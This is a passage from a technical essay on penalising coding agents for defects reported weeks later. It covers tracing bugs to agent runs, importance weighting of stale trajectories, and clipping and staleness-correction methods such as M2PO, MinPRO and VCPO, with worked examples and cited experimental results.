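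People made most of the modifications to agents' code by every count the researchers used. A search that stops at whoever last changed a line will therefore often find a person, who has no trajectory to which the penalty can be applied. When an agent modified agent code, it was almost always the one that had written the code. A wrong trace can then penalise the agent for an incomplete repair instead of the original fault. Claude Code made this kind of mistake in one of the Java cases, where it selected an incomplete fix as the source of the bug.

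Tracing a defect to the right pull request doesn't prove that the agent wrote the faulty line. Rahman and colleagues audited 325 merged pull requests attributed to agents and found that the agent had made every substantive change in 67.1%. People had made some of the changes in another 21.8% and all of them in 6.2%. The rest were unclear. To penalise the right tokens, a team has to match the faulty line to something the model wrote in its trajectory.

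In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) directly compared defects in 2,275 merged pull requests by agents and 2,275 by people in popular Python projects. They divided each project's period of agent activity into four equal parts. In each part, a smaller share of agents' pull requests than of people's contained a bug-inducing commit, but the difference was statistically significant only in the last part, where it was negligible in size.

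This is weak evidence that agents' code is as safe as human code. The researchers found fixes by searching commit messages for words such as "fix" and "fail", then traced them back with basic SZZ. So many commits in both groups were wrongly blamed that a real difference could easily shrink or disappear. The agents also worked mainly on repetitive, well-structured tasks, which may be inherently less risky.

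### Thirty wrong penalties in a hundred

Suppose a team traces 100 defect reports to 100 agent runs with 70% precision, close to what the better automated methods achieve. The training update then penalizes 70 runs that caused a defect and 30 that did not, making the agent less likely to repeat the sound runs as well as the faulty ones.

If the 30 errors are random, wrong penalties may fall on the model's runs on a task in proportion to how often it produces them. With on-policy data, their average effect on the gradient is then zero, because the probabilities of all possible runs add up to 1 and training cannot make every run less likely at once. The errors still add noise, which a larger batch reduces. If the runs come from an older version, random penalties push the current model away from that version's behavior in general, including what it did well.

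Tracing makes systematic errors. SZZ tends to return whoever last changed a line, so an agent that tidies the surrounding code during its task will be blamed for defects that others introduced.

For example, suppose an agent solves half of its tasks with a narrow patch and half with a patch that also tidies nearby code. Out of 1,000 changes of each kind, 35 cause a defect. The team traces all 70 defects correctly but also blames five sound narrow patches and 25 sound tidying ones. It therefore records 40 penalties for narrow patches and 60 for tidying, although the two are equally safe. If the agent tidies with probability $p$, the average push on the log-odds of tidying is

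$$p(1-p)\,(r_{\text{tidy}}-r_{\text{narrow}})$$

where $r$ is the average reward for each kind of patch. With a penalty of −1 per blamed change, this is 0.25 × (−0.060 + 0.040), or −0.005. With correct blame it would be zero. The agent learns to stop tidying.

Collecting more data makes the team far more confident in a difference that doesn't exist. With 1,000 changes of each kind, the gap of 20 penalties is about twice the typical chance variation of 10, so a cautious team might ignore it. With 10,000 of each, the gap grows to 200, while the chance variation grows only to about 32.

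To correct the bias, the team has to know how often it wrongly blames each kind of change. It could estimate those rates by checking a random sample of its traced reports with a more reliable method. In this example, subtracting the wrong blame, 25 from 60 and 5 from 40, leaves 35 in both cases.

### Running the same test on every version

A more reliable method is to write a test that reproduces the fault and run it on the commit just before the agent's change, the change itself, and later commits. If the test passes before the change and fails immediately after it, the failure began with that change. Git can automate the search by repeatedly halving the range of commits that could have introduced the failure, so searching 1,000 commits takes about ten test runs.

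The result depends on what the test simulates. The double charge could have happened in two ways, and the table shows how many times each version of the shop would charge the card.

| Version | First request charges the card, reply lost | First request fails, second charges the card, reply lost |
|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's change, no retry | 1 | 0 |
| Day 0, one retry | 2 | 1 |
| Day 12, function moved | 2 | 1 |
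| Day 27, three retries | 2 | 2 |
| Day 43, key added | 1 | 1 |

The failure traces to the agent's commit in the middle column and to the colleague's in the right-hand column. The developer needs the payment logs to know which sequence the customer ran into.

Kondo and colleagues ran tests like these on their four cases of dormant faults. Each test passed before the later commit, failed after it, and passed again after the fix, which confirmed that the later commit had triggered the failure. Under the instructions for AgentSZZ, by contrast, a commit that only triggers an existing fault doesn't count as its source. A team has to choose a definition of blame before it assigns penalties, because the test shows only when the failure began.

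Testing combinations that never existed in the project's history can reveal more. The right-hand test passes if the developer takes the day-27 code and adds only the key, and it also passes if she restores only the old retry limit. The failure therefore needed both the missing key and the higher limit, so the cause is shared.

This check isn't always possible. The developer may be unable to reproduce the failure, or to rebuild the day-0 snapshot because an old dependency is no longer available. If the agent's change created a new feature, the earlier commit has nothing to test. Timing faults may need many runs. If a fault shows up in one run out of 50, it takes about 150 clean runs to be 95% sure that a version doesn't have it. Lyu and colleagues left Git's automatic search out of their agent's tools because it requires compiling and running the code.

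Extrinsic bugs can make the test misleading. If the payment provider stopped recognising repeated requests on day 30, the day-0 code will fail against the provider's current service even though it worked on day 0, and the agent will appear to be at fault. To get the right answer, the developer needs a fake provider that behaves as the real one did on day 0, but she'll only think to build one if she already suspects that the provider has changed.

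## What can importance weighting correct, and what can it not?

On day 42, the trainer has a run produced by an old policy and a penalty meant for the current one. Importance weighting multiplies each old run's update by the ratio of the run's probability under the current policy to its probability under the policy that produced it.

Write $g(\tau)$ for the update that one run contributes: its advantage times the gradient of its log-probability. On-policy training averages $g(\tau)$ over runs of the current policy. Let $P_\theta(\tau)$ be the probability of a whole run under the current policy and $P_b(\tau)$ its probability under the behaviour policy. Multiplying and dividing each term by $P_b(\tau)$ leaves the sum unchanged but turns it into an average over old runs:

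$$\sum_\tau P_\theta(\tau)\,g(\tau)=\sum_\tau P_b(\tau)\,\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}\,g(\tau)$$

The fraction is the importance weight. To compute it, the trainer doesn't need to know how likely the tools were to return what they returned. Those probabilities appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel, as *META-Learning Eligibility Traces for More Sample Efficient Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) writes out:

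$$\frac{P_\theta(\tau)}{P_b(\tau)}=\frac{\prod_t \pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{\prod_t \pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}=\prod_t\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}$$

Here $p$ is the environment's probability of moving to the next state, for example by returning a certain test result. It cancels, leaving only the two models' probabilities for the tokens in the run. If three tokens have each become half as likely and the rest are unchanged, the weight is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.125.

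### Counting 400 old mistakes as 50

Suppose the day-0 policy omitted the idempotency key in 40% of payment tasks and the current policy omits it in 5%. The team has 1,000 old runs.

| Old runs | Number | Weight | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key omitted | 400 | 0.05 / 0.40 = 0.125 | 50 |
| Key included | 600 | 0.95 / 0.60 ≈ 1.583 | 950 |

The weighted counts are what 1,000 runs of the current policy would produce on average. The weights also correct the update. If each omission gets a penalty of −1 and every other run gets zero, penalising one omission at the current policy lowers the log-odds of omitting the key by 0.95 units, before multiplying by the learning rate. The 400 omissions therefore change the log-odds by a total of −380 without weights, but by −47.5 with them, the same as 50 omissions in fresh data.

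Weights also make randomly misplaced blame average out in old data, as it does in on-policy data. Suppose the team mistakenly penalises all 1,000 runs. Without weights, the penalties on the 400 omissions lower the log-odds of an omission by 380, while those on the 600 other runs raise them by only 30. With weights, the decrease and the increase are both 47.5, so they cancel.

Suppose the figures are reversed, so that the old policy omitted the key in 5% of tasks and the current one omits it in 40%. Each of the 50 old omissions gets a weight of 8, so together they count as 400. The weighted count is correct on average, but it depends on few cases. Seven more omissions than expected, an ordinary chance variation, would add 56 to it.

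Treating "omits the key" as a single action is a simplification. In practice, each weight is calculated from the probabilities of an exact sequence of tokens, so the 400 flawed runs get 400 different weights. These average about 0.125, but the checkout trajectory's own weight could be close to zero because the current model would name the variables differently. A team with only one report can't average out this variation.

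Multiplying thousands of ratios also produces extreme weights. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2025) explain in *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* that trainers therefore usually weight each token by its own ratio alone, a biased approximation that works best when the two policies are close. Weighting tokens this way corrects for how often the model makes a choice in a given situation, but not for how often it gets into that situation.

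Suppose the old agent used a certain payment library in 80% of tasks and omitted the key in half of those, while the current agent uses the library in 10% and still omits the key in half. Neither omits it with any other library. The weight for the whole run is again 0.125. With token ratios, the choice of library gets a weight of 0.125 but the omission gets 0.5/0.5, or 1, so the model receives the full penalty for omitting the key even though it now rarely uses the library.

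Cao, Yuan and Xie (2026) prove in *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* that such shortcuts can't be exact in general. If the objective is reward alone, training that reaches the best policy stays there only if the update's weights at that policy are proportional to the whole-run ratio, except on runs whose reward equals the baseline. Their proof assumes that each action has a single possible result, which suits text generation better than an agent whose tools can time out.

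### What the team has to keep

The behaviour policy must have given some probability to everything the current policy might do. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, call this a coverage condition and use it to show that the weighted average is unbiased. Suppose the current model makes 50 omissions in every 1,000 tasks, and 25 of them involve a payment library released on day 20. No day-0 run uses that library, so the estimate from the old data would be 25 omissions instead of 50, however many runs the team collected.

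The trainer also needs the old policy's token probabilities. Recording them during the run takes little space, since the values for 50,000 tokens fill 200 kilobytes at four bytes each. *ProRL Agent* (2026), a system for running agents during training, stores each message's token identifiers and log-probabilities as the model generates it and passes them to the trainer unchanged. A team that trains on data from ordinary product use may not have these probabilities. *Polar* (2026), which connects existing agent software to a trainer, notes that a model provider may return only text or tool calls.

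If the log-probabilities are missing, the team can recompute them from the old weights. If the weights are gone too, the team could estimate the behaviour policy from its recorded actions, an option mentioned in *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field. For a coding agent, that would mean training another language model to imitate the old one, and small errors on each token would multiply over a long run.

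A run that spans a weight update has more than one behaviour policy. *Stable Asynchrony* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a training system in which this can happen. If the checkout run began on version 100 and ended on version 101, each token's ratio must use the probability from the version that generated that token. Probabilities recorded during the run already come from the right version, but recomputing them requires both versions and a record of when the switch happened.

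The old runs must also be a fair sample of what the behaviour policy did. *On the Origin and Evolution of Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Zhou and Lan, 2026) lists filtering by reward as one thing that can make a batch unrepresentative. Late reports create this problem because they concern only failures. In the example, the trainer can leave out the 600 sound runs, since their reward is zero, but it must still divide the total penalty by all 1,000 runs. Dividing by the 400 reports would give an average penalty of −0.125 instead of −0.05.

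### When the serving and training software disagree

Even with fixed weights, a model can give the same token two different probabilities. Teams usually serve a model with software built for fast generation and train it with other software, and the two round numbers differently. Guan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Missing Old Logits in Asynchronous Agentic RL*, separate this disagreement from staleness by splitting each token's ratio:

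$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{q_b}=\frac{\pi_b}{q_b}\times\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_b}$$

$q_b$ is the probability that the serving software assigned to the token on day 0, and $\pi_b$ is the probability that the training software assigns to it with the same day-0 weights. Suppose these are 0.42 and 0.40, and the current policy assigns the token 0.05. The disagreement factor is 0.40/0.42 = 0.952 and the staleness factor is 0.05/0.40 = 0.125, so the full ratio is 0.05/0.42 = 0.119. The full ratio is the correct one because the serving software sampled the token.

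Small errors add up over many tokens, although a 5% error on one token hardly matters. If the two programs' log-probabilities differ by a random 0.01 per token, the differences over 10,000 tokens typically sum to about 1 in either direction, which multiplies or divides the weight by about 2.7.

Serving settings can cause a similar error. Many servers drop the least likely tokens before choosing one, which raises the probabilities of the rest. If the model gave the token a probability of 0.36 and the server raised it to 0.40, logging 0.36 gives a weight of 0.139 instead of the correct 0.125. Li, Zhou and Lan fix this by recording the probability the server actually used.

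They also found that the numerical disagreement stays roughly constant during training, while the effect of staleness grows as updates accumulate. To compare corrections, they trained Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, for 40 steps on Countdown, an arithmetic puzzle. In some runs the serving software used low-precision numbers, and in others it kept the initial weights throughout. One correction, score centring, subtracts the average gradient that the serving software's choices would produce at each point in the text.

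| Correction | Final accuracy, low-precision serving | Final accuracy, stale weights |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.4% | 0.2% |
| Importance weights, capped at 2 | 43.2% | 20.9% |
| Score centring | 46.5% | 12.2% |
| Both | 46.0% | 32.0% |

On-policy training raised the score from 8.2% to 46.5%. Centring alone fixed the rounding problem but not the staleness, and both corrections together recovered only part of the performance lost to stale weights. The test set had only 64 puzzles, so differences of about a point mean little.

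Splitting the ratio lets a trainer apply a different rule to each factor. *LongCat-Flash-Prover* (2026), a model for writing formal proofs, uses the same split and leaves out tokens to which the two programs assign very different probabilities. But the split requires $\pi_b$, and the old weights needed to compute it may be gone by the time a run reaches the trainer. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that avoids this problem by comparing the current policy directly with the log-probabilities recorded during generation.

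Guan and colleagues tested what happens when $\pi_b$ is missing, in a system where the lag was at most three versions. With exact values of $\pi_b$ from saved copies of the weights, a four-billion-parameter model averaged 27.3% on the delivery tasks of VitaBench, an agent benchmark. The average was 19.6% when a later version was used in place of the old one, and 25.9% when a moving average of past weights was used. On the retail tasks of another benchmark, the corresponding scores were much closer, at 66.2%, 64.0% and 65.7%.

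A six-week lag would make the moving average less reliable. Guan and colleagues set it near the middle of the range of versions in use, so with a lag of 200 versions it would be about 100 versions from the behaviour policy. They warn that the method may become unreliable when the gap is extreme. A team that expects late reports could instead compute and save $\pi_b$ for every merged change while it still has the old weights.

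### A new tokenizer or a new base model

A token's ratio is meaningful only if both models can assign that token a probability. If the models use different tokenizers, the programs that cut text into tokens, a function name might be two tokens for the old model and three for the new one. The stored probabilities would then have no matching probabilities from the new model.

Even with the same tokenizer, the tokens can differ from those the model generated, because agent software often keeps a conversation as text and encodes it again for each request. *Agent Lightning v1.0* (2026), a system for training agents through such software, gives an example in which the formatting template for Qwen models removes an earlier marker for the model's reasoning. The tokens that follow then have a different history from the one the model saw.

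Dong and Qin (2026), in *How Far Does Lossless Re-tokenization Move an RLVR Update?*, tested how sensitive training is to such changes by splitting tokens in two without altering the text. In a small model learning addition, splitting one token in 25 moved the update 0.556 times as far as replacing the whole batch with another. They also trained pairs of models on a fixed set of answers to maths problems, one with the original tokens and the other with one token in ten split. The model with the original tokens finished ahead in 14 of 18 pairs. The average lead was 1.6 percentage points (95% interval −1.2 to 3.8), so the true lead may be zero.

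Ordinary re-encoding has a much smaller effect, changing at most 0.08% of tokens in Dong and Qin's audit. A new tokenizer would presumably change far more, but their experiments don't measure that.

A team could try to compare the probabilities of the text itself, regardless of how it is split into tokens. An exact comparison has to add up the probabilities of every possible split, which Dong and Qin note is computationally hard. Using only the standard split usually changes the log-likelihood by less than half a percent, according to work they cite. On a long run, that could still be too much. If the log-likelihood is −3,000, a half-percent error is 15, which changes the weight by a factor of about three million.

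Importance weighting can correct for a replaced base model in theory, but not in practice. The derivation doesn't require the two policies to be versions of the same model, so the ratio of their probabilities exists as long as both can score the same tokens. But two unrelated models will differ on so many tokens that almost every old run gets a weight near zero. The correct average then depends on rare runs that no realistic batch contains.

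### Training without the old probabilities

In *ASymPO*, Liu, Yao and colleagues (2026) train on old answers using only the answers' tokens, their rewards and the current model's probabilities. When they simply left out the importance ratio, training collapsed on all three models they tried in experiments with maths problems. They blame old low-scoring answers that had become so improbable under the current model that they dominated the loss.

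ASymPO divides each answer's loss by the average negative log-probability of its tokens under the current model. If that average is 4 for one answer and 1 for another, ASymPO multiplies the less probable answer's loss by 1/4 and leaves the other's unchanged. With this change, training stayed stable, and average accuracy on all three models was within one percentage point of GRPO's, a standard method that does use the old probabilities.

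That result doesn't make ASymPO a substitute for importance weighting. In the checkout example, it would adjust the 400 omissions for how improbable their tokens have become, but it would not make them count as 50. It also needs several answers to each task, with advantages that add up to zero, whereas a merged change usually comes from a single run. Liu, Yao and colleagues tested it only on maths, and they caution that the current model's probabilities may not be informative enough when the behaviour policy is very far from the current one.

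Cao and colleagues describe another method that does not use the weights. It adds a KL penalty for moving away from a reference model. Under the policy that maximizes reward minus this penalty, that difference is the same for every run of a given task. If the trainer uses the group's average as the baseline, all the advantages are then zero and the policy does not change, even with old data. This method also requires a group of runs, and it changes the objective instead of recovering the on-policy gradient.

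In a related result, Yao and colleagues derive the usual update for methods that compare each answer with the average of its group. They start from the goal of raising reward while staying close to the current model, and they don't assume which policy wrote the answers. But they add that the update may settle on a poor policy if the data are unbalanced.

### When the code has changed as well as the policy

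The environment's probabilities cancel only if the environment is the same on both days. Otherwise the exact weight for the run has another product in it:

$$\prod_t\frac{\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)}{\pi_b(a_t\mid s_t)}\times\prod_t\frac{p_{42}(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}{p_0(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}$$

On day 0 the agent opened a file and found the payment function. A colleague moved the function on day 12, so the same command on day 42 returns something else. The probability of the old result, $p_{42}$, is now zero, which makes the weight of the entire run zero. Taken literally, the full correction would discard any run that read a file someone has since edited, and most files that agents work on do get edited.

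A trainer that uses only the policy ratio keeps these runs, but then estimates how the current policy would have done on the old code. The table shows how much that estimate can differ from the policy's performance now. In every row, the old policy omitted the key in 40% of payment tasks and the current policy would omit it in 5% of the same tasks, so an old omission has a weight of 0.125.

| What else has changed since day 0 | Weighted estimate of the average penalty | Actual average today |
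|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.05 | −0.05 |
| The payment provider now ignores repeated requests for an order | −0.05 | 0 |
| A higher retry limit triples the harm from a missing key | −0.05 | −0.15 |
| Users now ask only for refund code, where the policy omits the key in 20% of tasks | −0.05 | −0.20 |
| The shop now forbids automatic retries, and the agent still adds them | −0.05 | −1.00 |

If only the mix of tasks changes, the team can correct for it with another ratio. For example, if payment tasks fell from 10% of requests to 2%, the team can multiply their updates by 0.2, provided that the payment tasks themselves are still similar. This kind of ratio cannot account for a new rule or a change in the provider's service.

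An agent also changes its own environment, because each merged patch becomes part of the code that later runs start from. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (2023) points out that the standard methods for evaluating one policy with another policy's data, including whole-run importance weighting, apply only when the environment stays the same.

Using only recent data reduces the problem. In *Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments*, Liu, Chandak and colleagues (2023) found that even a short window can introduce enough bias to invalidate the confidence interval. They worked mainly on recommendation problems, where each decision is a single step. Their alternative uses old data to predict rewards and a small amount of new data to correct the predictions.

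In the checkout case, the old reports suggest that each omission lowers the score by 1, which gives a predicted average of −0.05 for the current policy. Suppose the team then checks 200 new payment tasks and finds ten omissions, none of which causes harm because the provider now ignores repeated requests. Each omission scores 1 higher than predicted, so the correction is 10/200, or +0.05, and the estimate becomes zero. If the old prediction had been right, the correction would have been zero and the estimate would have stayed at −0.05.

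The correction depends on knowing how the new tasks turned out, and reports on those may be weeks away too. The team would need a quicker way to judge the new runs, such as a test that drops the payment provider's reply.

How useful an old penalty remains depends on what caused the fault. Networks will keep losing replies however often developers rearrange the shop's code, so a penalty for retrying without a key is probably still useful, but a penalty for calling a function in the wrong order is of little use once someone has deleted the function. The runs that received these two penalties still get the same importance weight if they have become equally improbable under the current policy.

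## How much staleness can training tolerate?

Training has stayed stable on data 256 updates old in some published experiments and collapsed on data at most ten updates old in others. The outcome depends in part on run length, the learning rate and how the trainer handles extreme weights.

### Why trainers accept old data

In synchronous training, the trainer waits for the slowest run in each batch, and generation stops while the trainer updates the weights. Asynchronous training avoids these pauses by generating runs and updating weights at the same time. The generators load new weights periodically, and finished runs wait in a pool, so the trainer has usually made a few more updates by the time it uses a run.

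Coding agents stand to gain a lot from asynchronous training because their runs are slow. *Prosperity Before Collapse* (Zheng, Zhao and Chen, 2026) estimates that a run on a software task can take more than 100 minutes and its tests another 5 to 20. If an update takes 60 seconds, the model changes about 120 times before the reward arrives, even with no queue. When Huang and colleagues trained a model to solve competition maths problems with tools, asynchronous training matched the best synchronous accuracy in about 42 hours instead of 105, using data at most two updates old.

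Many systems cap the age of their data. Li and colleagues describe two designs. AReaL limits how far generation can run ahead of training and puts older runs into batches first. DORA keeps a fixed number of model versions in use and retires the oldest only after collecting all its runs. Tightening the cap keeps data fresher but leaves processors idle. When Li and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter model under several caps, looser caps slowed early learning, with the largest slowdown at a cap of eight updates.

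The PACE training system discards finished runs when the pool grows too large. If the target is 100 runs and the pool holds 125, it aims to discard 20%. It ranks runs by age, counting waiting time in full but generation time only to the extent that the model's probabilities for the text have since changed. Ranking by total age would discard runs on hard problems more often, because they take longer to answer. PACE matched synchronous training on maths with 47.1% less GPU time.

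A six-week-old trajectory would exceed any age limit of this kind. To learn from the double charge, a team has to exempt the trajectory from the limit and reweight it to correct for its age.

### Why exact weights fail on long runs

The exact weight for a run is the product of its token ratios, and products of thousands of numbers spread out very widely. Effective sample size measures the damage. For $B$ runs with weights $w_i$, it is

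$$\text{ESS}=\frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

Four runs with equal weights have an effective sample size of 4. If the weights are 97, 1, 1 and 1, the effective sample size drops to 1.06, so the batch provides little more information than a single run.

Suppose that the logarithm of each token's ratio varies independently with variance $v$. Over $T$ tokens, the logarithm of the run's weight then has variance $\sigma^2=Tv$ and is close to normally distributed, which makes the weight log-normal. The average weight is 1 and the average squared weight is $e^{\sigma^2}$, so in a large sample

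$$\frac{\text{ESS}}{B}\approx e^{-\sigma^2}$$

A per-token variance of 0.0001 means a typical token's probability has changed by about 1%. A run of 1,000 tokens then has a $\sigma^2$ of 0.1, and the effective size of a batch of such runs is 90% of its actual size. That falls to 37% at 10,000 tokens and to about 0.005% at 100,000 tokens, where a team would need some 22,000 old runs to learn as much as from one fresh run.

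The 1% figure is plausible. In their experiment with tools, Huang and colleagues used an effective sample size of 55% as the reference for fresh data, compared with 100% for shorter maths answers. If the weights were log-normal, 55% would correspond to a $\sigma^2$ of 0.6. The answers had at most 12,288 tokens, so the variance per token was at least 0.00005 before any staleness, presumably because of differences between the serving and training software.

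The usable sample shrinks faster with lag when successive updates push the model in the same direction. Suppose ten updates bring the variance of the log-ratios, $\sigma^2$, to 0.1. If the updates are unrelated, 200 of them bring it to 2, which leaves 14% of the sample. If they all push in one direction, the log-ratios grow 20-fold and their variance 400-fold, to 40, which leaves nothing usable. Training falls between these cases because its updates are meant to move the model in a consistent direction but are noisy.

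Huang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model on competition maths with a lag of up to ten updates, using whole-run weights capped at 8. The effective sample size shrank first, and then the model's behaviour shifted abruptly and its accuracy fell. Adjusting the learning rate in response to the falling effective sample size prevented the collapse, which suggests that the fall was at least part of the cause and not merely a symptom of a model that was already drifting.

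### Capping, clipping and averaging

The simplest remedy is to truncate the weights at a fixed maximum. IMPALA, a 2018 system for training game-playing agents on many machines, did this in its V-trace correction, and several language-model trainers now do it too. Truncation prevents one run from dominating a batch, but it undercounts behaviour that has become much more common since the old runs, so it weakens the correction most when a fault has spread. Suppose the old policy omitted the idempotency key in 1% of payment tasks and the current one omits it in 40%. Each of the ten omissions in 1,000 old runs should count as 40, or 400 in total. With a cap of 8, they count as only 80.

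Most trainers instead clip the ratio of each token separately, as GRPO does. For a token with ratio $r$ and advantage $A$, the quantity to maximise is

$$\min\big(rA,\ \text{clip}(r,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A\big)$$

where the clip function keeps $r$ within the given limits and $\varepsilon$ is commonly 0.2. Once a rewarded token has become more than 20% more likely, or a penalised token more than 20% less likely, the gradient for that token is zero. This stops repeated updates from pushing a token too far.

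Clipping can prevent a late penalty from having any effect. If we treat the omission as a single token whose probability has fallen from 0.40 to 0.05, its ratio is 0.125. Exact weighting would apply an eighth of the penalty, but clipping applies none, even though the current model still omits the key in 5% of cases. If the probability has instead risen from 0.05 to 0.40, the ratio is 8. Clipping doesn't limit penalised tokens that have become more likely, so the update applies eight times the penalty.

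Zheng and colleagues found that clipping also removes some of the most informative tokens. In 90 million tokens from training on old data, the ratios tended to move furthest on tokens where the model had several plausible continuations. Words that begin a step of reasoning, such as "First", "Thus" and "verify", were among the most frequently clipped. An agent's choice between a plain retry and one with a key probably depends on that kind of token too.

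GSPO, another common method, uses one ratio for the whole run but takes its geometric mean over the tokens, which keeps it close to 1 however long the run is. As a result, a run's length can decide whether its penalty counts. If two penalised runs are both eight times less likely under the current policy, the mean ratio is 0.9979 for a run of 1,000 tokens and 0.9998 for a run of 10,000. Zheng and colleagues used GSPO with a recommended lower limit of 0.9997. At that setting, the short run contributes nothing and the long run counts almost in full, whereas exact weighting would count each as an eighth of a run.

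### Weights that take earlier tokens into account

Neither clipping nor averaging fixes the problem in the payment-library example, where the faulty token's own ratio does not reflect how rarely the current agent chooses the library. Lei, Cheng and Tao (2026) show in *Stabilizing Off-policy LLM Optimization with Prefix Importance Ratio* that a token's exact weight is the product of its own ratio and the ratios of all earlier tokens. This contradicts Zheng and colleagues, who describe the unclipped update with separate token ratios as unbiased. Their claim holds only if the text before each token is taken as given.

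The derivation also assumes an advantage averaged over what the current policy would do next. A defect report instead reflects what the old policy did, so even this weight isn't exact for the checkout run.

The product of earlier ratios becomes extreme on long runs, so Lei and colleagues replace it with the smallest earlier ratio. Their method, MinPRO, multiplies that by the token's own ratio and limits the result. In the library example, the smallest earlier ratio is 0.125 and the omission's own ratio is 1, so MinPRO gives the correct weight of 0.125. MinPRO gives the wrong weight when several choices have changed. If one earlier token has become half as likely and another twice as likely, the product is 1 but MinPRO uses 0.5. It therefore tends to give old runs too little influence.

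The error from using the minimum of the ratios did less harm than the noise from using their product. With data 64 to 79 updates old, an eight-billion-parameter model averaged 58.3% on seven maths benchmarks with the minimum, 57.3% with the geometric mean and 52.7% with the product.

### M2PO and VCPO

M2PO, the method Zheng and colleagues propose, drops only the tokens whose probabilities have changed most. It squares the logarithm of the ratio for each token that ordinary clipping might remove, then drops the tokens with the largest values until the average of the rest is at most 0.04. This average is the second moment of the log-ratio.

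Suppose ten tokens in a penalised batch have all become less likely, seven of them by 5%, two by 26% and one by 63%. Ordinary clipping removes the three tokens that fell by 26% or more. M2PO removes only the one that fell by 63%, because the mean squared log-ratio of the other nine is about 0.02, which is below its limit.

The limit applies to the whole batch, so whether a penalty is used in training can depend on unrelated tokens. The squared log-ratio for the omission whose probability fell from 0.40 to 0.05 is 4.3. M2PO would keep that token if the batch had at least 108 other eligible tokens whose probabilities had hardly changed. If their probabilities had changed more, M2PO would discard that token first.

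M2PO also allows much more drift than exact weighting of whole runs could handle. If every token had a squared log-ratio of 0.04 and the changes were independent, $\sigma^2$ would reach 10 after 250 tokens. M2PO can work with that much drift because it weights tokens separately and accepts the resulting bias, so its success isn't evidence that whole-run weights can work on old data.

VCPO, from Huang and colleagues, keeps whole-run weights capped at 8 but shrinks the learning rate when few runs dominate the batch:

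$$\eta_{\text{eff}}=\eta\sqrt{\frac{\rho_{\text{off}}}{\rho_{\text{on}}}}$$

Here $\eta$ is the usual learning rate, $\rho_{\text{off}}$ is the batch's effective sample size as a share of its actual size, and $\rho_{\text{on}}$ is the same share for fresh data. If $\rho_{\text{off}}$ falls to a quarter of $\rho_{\text{on}}$, the learning rate halves. The square root comes from a rule of thumb for the Adam family of optimisers that a batch four times as large supports steps twice as large. VCPO also picks the reward baseline that makes the update least noisy. Each change improved stability and accuracy on its own.

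When Huang and colleagues instead cut the learning rate to a tenth for the whole run, training avoided the collapse but was slower and ended at a lower accuracy.

Smaller steps reduce the noise but add their own bias, because the learning rate drops in exactly the batches that contain a heavily weighted run. Such runs therefore count for less on average, as do the fresh runs in the same batches. Suppose a trainer adds one old run with a late defect report to 511 fresh runs, and the old run has a weight of 100. VCPO computes the effective sample size from uncapped weights, so the effective sample size falls from 512 to about 36 and the learning rate drops by about three quarters. The late report would slow learning from every other run in the batch, whereas it would have almost no effect if the old run's weight were near zero.

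### Training on data 256 updates old

Zheng and colleagues stored each batch of answers for a fixed number of updates, then trained on it once. They made four updates per batch, so a nominal lag of 256 means 256 to 259 updates, and the "fresh" data is up to three updates old. Until answers that old existed, the original model generated the data. They trained six models on maths problems for about 4,000 updates and tested them on eight sets of maths questions.

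| Model | GRPO, fresh data | GRPO, 256 updates old | GSPO, 256 updates old | M2PO, 256 updates old |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 33.0% | 30.4% | 30.1% | 36.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 25.2% | 22.5% | 22.6% | 25.3% |
| Qwen3 4B | 50.7% | 40.1% | 43.2% | 51.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 49.3% | 45.7% | 44.7% | 48.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 53.6% | 46.7% | – | 55.1% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51.6% | 47.0% | – | 52.6% |

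GRPO lost between 2.6 and 10.6 percentage points when trained on old data, while M2PO trained on old data roughly matched or beat GRPO trained on fresh data. On the 32-billion-parameter model, GRPO clipped 1.22% of tokens and M2PO dropped 0.06%. Another result suggests that the tokens GRPO clipped, though few, mattered. When Zheng and colleagues removed the clipping, training on old data at first did better than with clipping, and sometimes as well as training on fresh data, but it later collapsed.

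Each score comes from the best checkpoint in its run, so it doesn't show whether the model later got worse. The gain on the 1.7-billion-parameter model also can't be attributed to old data being better than fresh, because the two columns use different methods. Comparing M2PO with itself at different lags avoids this second problem. On the seven-billion-parameter maths model, lags of 0, 32, 64, 128 and 256 updates led to nearly the same final accuracy, though early progress was slower at the larger lags.

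In the one experiment on code, Zheng and colleagues trained a small model on programming-contest problems, and M2PO with old data again did about as well as GRPO with fresh data. But contest programs are short and self-contained, and a test suite can check them immediately.

Lei and colleagues also found that accuracy need not fall much as the lag grows. With MinPRO, their eight-billion-parameter model averaged 59.3% on nearly fresh data, 57.3% on data 128 to 143 updates old and 57.2% on data 256 to 271 updates old. With GRPO, the average dropped from 57.8% to 46.4% at a lag of 32 to 47 updates. These scores also come from the best checkpoint.

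VCPO stayed stable at lags up to 128 updates and matched synchronous training on maths. For runs with tool calls, though, Huang and colleagues allowed a lag of only two, because those runs were longer and contained more unusual text from tools. Of all these tests, the one with tool calls most resembles a coding agent's work.

### The learning rate sets the distance

Song and colleagues varied both the learning rate and the lag. They trained Llama models with one and three billion parameters on maths, using GRPO with no extra correction for staleness. The generators received new weights every 8, 16 or 32 updates, so the lag grew from zero to just under that interval and then reset. The table shows how many updates passed before the reward collapsed, and the results were the same for both models.

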